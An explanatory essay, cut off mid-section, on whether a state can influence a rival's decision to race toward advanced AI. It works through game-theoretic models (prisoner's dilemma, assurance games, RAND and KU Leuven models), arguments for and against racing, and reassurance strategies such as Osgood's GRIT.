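# Whether a State Can Influence Whether Its Rivals Race, Through Signals, Agreements and Incentives

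## What a race is and how one state can affect another's choice

A technology race between states is a competition in which each side speeds up, and accepts more danger, because it fears that the other will develop the technology first. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons. Many American officials now describe competition with China over artificial intelligence as a race. People who argue for speed often rely on the claim that the rival is hurrying and will keep hurrying whatever anyone else does.

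If a state's own conduct gives its rival reasons to hurry or slow down, then the state is creating part of the danger it is trying to escape. Opinion divides roughly four ways. Some people think a rival will race regardless of what the state does. Some think restraint and reassurance can slow it, some trust only agreements that each side can check, and some favor pressure and rewards.

In an AI race, the prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in such a race: the rival may win, the contest may start a war, or humans may lose control of the resulting system. Loss of control would harm the loser as well as the winner, which matters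 a good deal for whether a state can benefit from restraint.

### Races and ordinary competition

Much rivalry is not a race in this sense. Two countries can both invest heavily in AI because it makes their firms richer, and each would do so even if the other did not exist. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes AI competition in similar terms, as driven by profit and led by firms that are not building weapons and that measure success in revenue and market share. A rough test for a race is whether a state would slow down or take more care if its rival dropped out for good, since a state whose pace has domestic causes would carry on as before.

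US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the logic of racing when he said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Alignment here means how closely what an AI system does matches what people want from it.

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more states with comparable forces raise military spending abnormally fast, at the same time, because of each other. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, during arms races. On that measure, Scharre found no AI arms race in 2021. His spending figures are long out of date, and military budgets are a poor gauge for AI because private firms do most of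 the investing.

Scharre also warned that believing in a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because militaries may be tempted to field AI systems before testing them properly. Militaries already cut testing for reasons other than competition with a rival. Under schedule pressure, the American V-22 Osprey aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

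Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because, they argue, AI has no finish line. They say discoveries leak, so a lead brings little and soon shrinks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Others expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Nobody has settled the question, but a government's own belief is more useful than the truth for predicting what it will do, and talk of a race can spread the belief that there is one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

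### The security dilemma

Fear can start a race between two states that would both prefer not to race. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade.

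In the Anglo-German naval race, Britain needed a large fleet to keep its sea lanes open. When Germany began to build a powerful one too, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, since Germany did build its navy against Britain. But the British fleet also threatened Germany, whether Britain intended it to or not, because it could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. The Germans knew this very well, but the British tended to forget it.

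Officials who think this way can overlook the option of both sides holding back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author considered what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

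The political scientist Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre draws on, argues that a state is sometimes better off arming, even though its rival will respond, and sometimes better off choosing restraint or arms control. The better choice depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose between racing and restraint (building more slowly, building less, or not using an advantage) without knowing what the other will choose. In each cell of the tables, the left number is the outcome's value to A and the right number is its value to B.

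In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and each get 1, when they could each have had 3 by holding back.

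In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. The game is also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The latter name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts but go hungry if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

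Here A's best choice depends on what B does. A prefers restraint if B shows restraint (4 to 3) and racing if B races (2 to 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 1 + 4*p* from racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

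This is why a promise alone doesn't change A's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. If B promises to hold back and A believes it, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. Believing the promise makes racing more tempting, because racing gains A 2 points if B holds back and only 1 if B races. In an assurance game, the same promise may be enough to make A hold back if it raises A's confidence in B's restraint from, say, one-half to three-quarters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the general point that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt (another name for an assurance game), which is the easier problem.

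A promise to hold back may fail even in an assurance game, because a state that has secretly decided to race would make the same promise. It still wants its rival to hold back, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a statement that does not itself change anyone's payoff and does not bind the speaker. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

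*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the race to superintelligence as an assurance game. In its account, a commitment device changes what the outcomes are worth to the state that adopts it, while verification makes cheating visible without changing those values. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they look to verification. Jervis saw a further obstacle, since leaders cannot bind their successors and a state that is content today may not be content in ten years.

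Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the answer depends on whether a state's advantage from finishing first rather than second outweighs the danger that rushing creates for everyone.

### What one state can change

Jervis reasoned that cooperation becomes more likely when both sides gain more from mutual restraint, when either side gains less from exploiting the other, or when each has more reason to expect restraint from the other. A state can try to influence a rival's choice by changing any of these conditions.

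A state can change its rival's beliefs about its intentions, represented by *p*. The view that restraint and reassurance work depends on this, and on the real situation being something like an assurance game. Its supporters emphasize costly signals, which are acts that a state with other intentions would be less willing to take. How much persuading the rival needs depends on the stakes. If mutual restraint were worth 10 in the assurance game instead of 4, A would hold back if it thought B was more than about 22 percent likely to do the same.

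A state can change its rival's beliefs about the danger of the technology. Suppose both sides come to think that if either races, both suffer an expected loss of 3 from accidents or loss of control. Subtracting 3 from every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which anybody races leaves mutual restraint at 3, but lowers racing against restraint from 5 to 2, a mutual race from 1 to −2, and restraint against racing from 0 to −3. The result is an assurance game, in which promises of restraint might work, whereas they are useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is still risky, because a state whose rival races anyway gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing. The view that shared safety standards can slow a race depends on both sides agreeing about the danger in this way.

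A state can change its rival's ability to check whether it is racing. If each side in a prisoner's dilemma would immediately detect the other's racing and respond by racing too, neither could get the 5 for racing alone for long, and the real choice would be between 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. But if a state can hide its racing until it gains an advantage, it can still get the 5. This is the basis for the view that only verified agreements work. Abraham and colleagues add that punishment can deter cheating only where the other side can detect it.

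A state can also penalize a rival for racing or reward it for restraint. In both tables, a penalty or reward of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. The view that pressure and inducements work rests on this reasoning. Export controls, which legally limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines abroad, act as a penalty. An offer to share the technology's benefits with a state that holds back acts as a reward.

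A state can also make coming second less frightening. Jervis thought that fear of exploitation, which scores 0 in both tables, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. Americans who disagreed over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb were, in effect, arguing about how bad that outcome would be. Opponents believed that their country could live with a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

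Anyone who holds that a rival will race regardless must also hold that none of these four things can change enough to affect its choice. The opposing view has a difficulty too, because a single act can both discourage a rival from racing and encourage it. Export controls, for example, make racing more expensive but may also persuade the rival that it faces an enemy.

### States and companies

The games treat each state as a single player, but in the United States, companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete with each other at least as visibly as with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual AGI race is among mostly American companies. In the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players produced races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly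 between states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and firms follow, which keeps the mathematics simple. But a president's promise of restraint has little effect if firms are free to ignore it.

A rival state may not distinguish between the US government and US AI companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) focuses on the government, even though it accepts that companies have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI. The government can buy what the companies make, and may form closer ties with them in future. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also think the ties are closer than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to the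 power of the American state. If the US government wants to reassure China, it therefore has to take into account companies it does not direct, because China may interpret their product launches as government signals even when no official intended them.

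## The view that a rival will race whatever one does

People who hold this view usually make two claims. The first is that the rival has already decided to race, so restraint by their own side would not slow it down. The second is that racing is better for their own side whether or not the rival races, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. A government that believed both claims would see no point in restraint, because it would lose the contest without making anyone safer.

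### The prize and the price of holding back

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side.

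Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and possibly a lead of only months if AI systems began to speed up AI research. He did not expect nuclear weapons to protect the losing side, since better sensors might find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones might sabotage its missiles. He also thought China could win, because it had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and because poor security at American AI companies would let it steal their advances.

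Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But a state that secretly began a crash programme to build superintelligence might get an unbeatable lead within months. Each side would know that the other could do this, and that fear would break the agreement even if neither had planned to cheat. He added that any government impressed enough by AI to worry about its safety would also understand the value of winning the race.

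The argument has since become a standard reply to calls for a ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, answered that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this reply as a typical example of the case against a pause. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* had already made a similar point about the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons. In September 2026, two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and ITIF, a technology policy think tank,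 responded with *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026).

AEI's evidence that China would carry on was a speech in which Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, set out a path to superintelligence. ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese tech company had seriously promoted the idea. The speech came about a month before the call for a ban, but Roussel and colleagues place it shortly after, which makes it look like a Chinese response to Western hesitation. TMTPOST's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (2025) reported it on 24 September, along with a promise to spend more than the $53 billion Alibaba had already committed to AI infrastructure over three years. The speech is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but the United States was not holding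 back at the time, so we can infer little from it about what China would do if the United States did.

AEI was also attacking a proposal that few people make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for a treaty that China would sign. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, because it would not stop superintelligence, and calls for an international prohibition that each side can verify. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the milder safety rules now under discussion would change the race by 1 or 2 percent, whereas the United States started with ten times China's computing power. Handing the advantage to China is a serious objection to a unilateral ban, but the case for racing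 over a mutual ban has to rest on Aschenbrenner's argument about secret crash programmes.

### Reasons for racing at home

A rival could also keep racing for reasons unrelated to what other states do. The most obvious is profit. Alibaba, for example, wants to sell more cloud computing. China's government wants AI to raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems, according to Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. National prestige matters too, and in 2017 Beijing set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Bureaucracies also gain a stake in continuing as their budgets grow. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

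Self-sufficiency is a less clear case. A government that wants its own chip industry will invest in one whether or not its rival shows restraint in building AI. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that cutting China off from American chips would encourage it to make its own. If he was right, part of China's drive for self-sufficiency is a response to American policy.

The evidence about domestic motives is better for the United States, and much of it comes from lobbying. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, where the company used the rivalry to justify faster data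 center construction, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has its own interests here, since it focuses on catastrophic risks and has supported several of the organizations that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

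Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes attempts to block state AI laws to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". Thierer, who supports blocking those laws, told a congressional committee in 2025 that doing so would help American innovators compete with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri argues that the race narrative survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

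If companies exaggerated China's efforts in order to win contracts and avoid regulation, Washington has less reason to believe that China is racing, and less reason to race itself. But the same companies would still want contracts and light regulation if China slowed down, and they would find another argument. A Chinese official who studied their lobbying could reasonably conclude that Chinese restraint would not slow America.

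A state can have domestic reasons to build AI without having domestic reasons to take extra risks with it. Beall (2025) told Congress that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". Growth and profit give China reason to stay in the commercial race, but much less reason to rush towards a system it may not be able to control, unless it fears that the United States will build one first. The two races can overlap, however, since a company can pursue superintelligence as a product, as Wu's speech shows.

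Aschenbrenner himself thought that American actions would affect China. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI as American companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters, so in his account American speed is one cause of China's decision to race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a deal in which China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules on its safety, in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He thought China would accept because it would have no better option. He therefore believed that pressure and rewards work, but that restraint does not work before the race is nearly over.

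### When racing is the best reply

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a simple model that can test the claim that racing is always the better choice. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is worth something because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

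A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from one-half to 1 − *x*. This gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the cost is larger, it is an assurance game. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one-quarter, so that the gain is 2. A country's payoffs are then:

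| | Both at baseline | Accelerates alone | Stays at baseline alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When *c* is 1, a country does better by accelerating even if its rival does not (7 to 6). When *c* is 3, it does better by staying at baseline (6 to 5).

In both rows, accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. One accelerating country imposes the full harm *c* on everybody, so a country that holds back alone still bears *c* and loses half its chance of winning. This supports the advocates of racing on an important point. But because it holds in both rows, the danger of falling behind, which they mostly talk about, doesn't show which game is being played. The dominance argument also requires that a state would gain by racing against a rival it knew had stopped.

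Aschenbrenner may not have believed this. He valued a two-year lead because it would let the United States slow down, perhaps by six months at a critical moment, to make sure its systems were safe. He thought that with a two-month lead it would have to rush. This suggests he would choose more caution if the rival were less of a threat.

Countries will make more than one decision about AI policy, so Abraham and colleagues also made a version of the game in which countries choose again each round until somebody develops AGI. Repetition can make cooperation possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because players who expect to keep meeting can threaten to punish cheating later. But if they know which round is the last, both cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. AGI complicates this because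 it ends the game, but nobody knows in advance when it will arrive.

Let *n* be the probability that a round passes without AGI. When that happens, each country collects an interim return from the progress it has made. In the simplest version, both countries choose a pace and stick to it, and mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − *n*)/*n*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

is smaller than the extra interim return that a country gets from mutual restraint compared with accelerating alone. With the numbers above and *c* at 1, the part in square brackets equals 1. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, restraint needs to earn only 0.11 more per round. At 50 percent it must earn 1 more, and at 20 percent it must earn 4 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when people will worry most about safety.

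Countries can do better if each responds to what the other does. Suppose both stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, this arrangement holds as long as mutual restraint leaves each country better off before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration would.

Domestic motives can make cooperation harder. A company that sells AI earns money by releasing better systems sooner, so accelerating may earn more than restraint in every round before AGI arrives. But two countries that both slow down might avoid some expensive duplication. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

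Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds, sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike makes the contest less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misaligned systems.

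### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and use them to argue against it. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman think that if all this is true, a race is extremely dangerous in three ways for the state that joins it.

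A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers and chip factories before the project could succeed. A state could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the technology, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed; if it could hide an enormous industrial effort, which is unlikely; or if the race were so close that the rival still hoped to win, in which case the state's own victory would be far from certain.

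If the state avoided a war, it might still lose control of the system. Anything powerful enough to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also depends on AI improving very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up, and AI is hardest to control when it improves quickly. If the state did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over everyone else in the country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt American democracy would survive that.

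They treat the race as an assurance game because they think each state would rather have no race than win one. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

The weakest assumption is that racing alone is worth only 2. A government that is confident it can control its system, and finish before anyone attacks, will value racing alone much more highly. If that value rises above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and an argument about what rational states should believe will not help if governments believe something else. The danger to democracy also does not weigh equally on both sides. Aschenbrenner warned that superintelligence could free a dictator from the threat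 of coups and uprisings, which a dictator might consider an advantage.

Katzke and Futerman supply a good counterexample themselves. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than 20 percent. But if China could bring the 20 percent down to 5 percent, by whatever means, the same government would do better to stop.

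### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues show in more detail how the game changes with the stakes. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that called for the ban. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. There are five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
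|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leading state is ahead (0 means the two are level) |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much better it is to finish first than second (0 means no better, 1 means the winner takes everything) |
| Cost of loss of control, *C* | How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states |
| Uncertainty, σ | How weakly capability and haste determine who wins |
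| Safety level, *s* | The probability that the winner's system stays under control (1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races) |

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. The safety level of 0.85 means a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. This figure is only a reasonable guess, which Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

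A state that races while its rival pauses gains a speed bonus, *b*, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.2, the bonus is 0.75. This raises an evenly matched racer's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent and lowers the paused state's to 32 percent.

Depending on these quantities, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
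| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races |

Two thresholds determine which world applies. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both states pause, which is one-half when they are level. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* > [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1

and will pause even though its rival is racing if

*C* > [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × *L* − 1.

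Roussel and colleagues present the results as maps of the four worlds. The following figures were calculated from their formulas for two evenly matched states, with a safety level of 0.85 when racing.

| *W* | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses when *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.12 (so always) | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

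In the top row, the states are in Preemption if *C* is below 0.76, in Trust if it is between 0.76 and 2.16, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. When *W* is 1, a safe loss scores 0, so *C* measures how much worse loss of control is than losing to the rival. A government that regards the two as equally bad, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's counterexample, has a *C* of 0 and will race whatever its rival does, so the dominance argument is correct for it. The argument fails once a government thinks that loss of control is worse than defeat by more than 0.76 times the difference between defeat and victory.

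### What could change a rival's choice

In this model, one state can affect several of the numbers that its rival acts on. For example, evidence about how hard advanced AI is to control can raise the rival's estimate of *C*. Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.2 and the states are level. If *C* is 1, a state should pause only if it is about 70 percent confident that its rival will. If *C* is 2, it needs to be only 6 percent confident. Someone who wanted China to pause might therefore achieve more by persuading its leaders that superintelligence is dangerous than by persuading them that the United States is trustworthy.

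A believable promise to share the benefits and leave the loser alone would lower *W* in the model by making second place less frightening. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.5 removes the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. American talk of dominance has the opposite effect. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese planner who believed him would set *W* close to 1.

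If leads in AI shrink as quickly as Arbel and Tokson think, *W* is small whatever either side promises. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, which fits their view. Aschenbrenner would reply that the last few months before superintelligence differ from all earlier months.

Uncertainty also favors restraint. When σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, haste becomes a more reliable way to win and both thresholds rise steeply. The parameter σ is better understood as the role of luck in deciding who builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always does.

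A capability gap gives the two states different interests. If *W* is 1, σ is 0.2 and the gap is 0.2, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause. When *C* is between about 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The trailing state races, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. This is the Subversion world, and it matches what AEI fears from a unilateral American pause. When *C* is above 1.57, the trailing state pauses too.

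Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a close contest is a reason to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start might as well run, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel. They accept that AI may have "momentum", meaning each extra step ahead is worth more than the last. In that case, a state that is well ahead gains by racing harder, while evenly matched states spend a great deal and gain little.

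Roussel and colleagues say almost the opposite, that states are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. Both views can be right, because evenly matched states have the most to gain from a truce, but each also has a strong reason to race if the other might. In Goldstein and Salib's account, rivals can agree not to race and check whether the other has stopped, while the states in Roussel and colleagues' model have to choose without an agreement.

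### Limits of the models

The table's most surprising result, that a state might pause while its rival races, depends on the model's odd assumption that a state that pauses can still win. An evenly matched state that pauses against a racer keeps a 32 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, its system is perfectly safe. "Pausing" here means something like proceeding with great care. If it meant giving up all chance of winning, the rival would certainly win and the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent, the same as if both raced. Racing would then be the best reply to a racer however large *C* was, as it is in RAND's model. A unilateral halt is therefore much harder to justify than unilateral caution.

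The model also has only two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make restraint rarer, and that a state free to choose again might pause until the benefit of extra safety fell below the benefit of getting ahead. They treat each government as a single decision-maker, although a party facing an election may care more about the next two years than about superintelligence. They also end the game when the first superintelligence appears, even though the loser might later build a dangerous one too.

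Restraint depends on what governments believe about the danger of AI, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to take that danger more seriously. They point to open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because most of it comes from the United States and Britain, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Transformer notes.

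The assumption that both states share the same view of *C* is probably the most important one. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption about costs and benefits, and both groups suggest relaxing it in future work. Other researchers have modeled rivals who know different things about each other, but a simple calculation from Roussel and colleagues' formulas is enough to show the problem. Suppose two states are evenly matched, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, but one puts *C* at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would have paused with a partner, but its *C* is below 2.16, so it races too.

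## The view that restraint and reassurance can slow a rival

Real governments have to guess what their rivals want, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that each state knows. Supporters of reassurance think a state can persuade a rival that it does not intend to exploit the rival's restraint or threaten its survival. If this works, the state can slow its rival without a treaty, as long as the rival is racing mainly out of fear.

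### Osgood's procedure

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He saw the nuclear arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked equal threats from the other, and he wanted to reverse the spiral. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

A state using GRIT announces a small conciliatory step and then carries it out, whether or not the rival has responded. It invites the rival to reply with a step of its own but does not demand one, because a demand would turn the step into an offer that the rival could reject. If the rival does not respond, the state continues for a while, since a suspicious government may mistake the first step for a trick. The state keeps the means to retaliate throughout and takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. The Belfer Center at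 Harvard explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made his approach to the Soviet Union in 1963.

Psychologists tested parts of the method in the laboratory. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note in Osgood's style, which said the opponent would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. The rest received no note.

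Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds. This is surprising, because by then the opponent was cooperating every time and was easy to exploit. Perhaps the players feared that cheating would end the cooperation, or cared about more than their own points. Either way, they behaved as if the game were closer to an assurance game.

In a similar experiment with 96 people, some players chose after the simulated player had chosen, so they could easily exploit its cooperation. In the middle ten rounds, the simulated player either kept cooperating half the time or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. The results again favored conciliation.

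These experiments are good evidence that an unconditional offer does not always invite exploitation. But the players were risking points in a game, and the opponent was programmed to be kind. A government that trusts the wrong rival could lose a war, so it has much more reason than the players did to ask whether an offer is genuine.

### Why a signal has to be costly

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

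A state is peaceful here if it has the preferences of the assurance game, and aggressive if it has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Any state that holds back risks being exploited by its rival, but an aggressive state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. An aggressive state therefore has more to lose by holding back, and some aggressive states will be unwilling to do it just to look peaceful.

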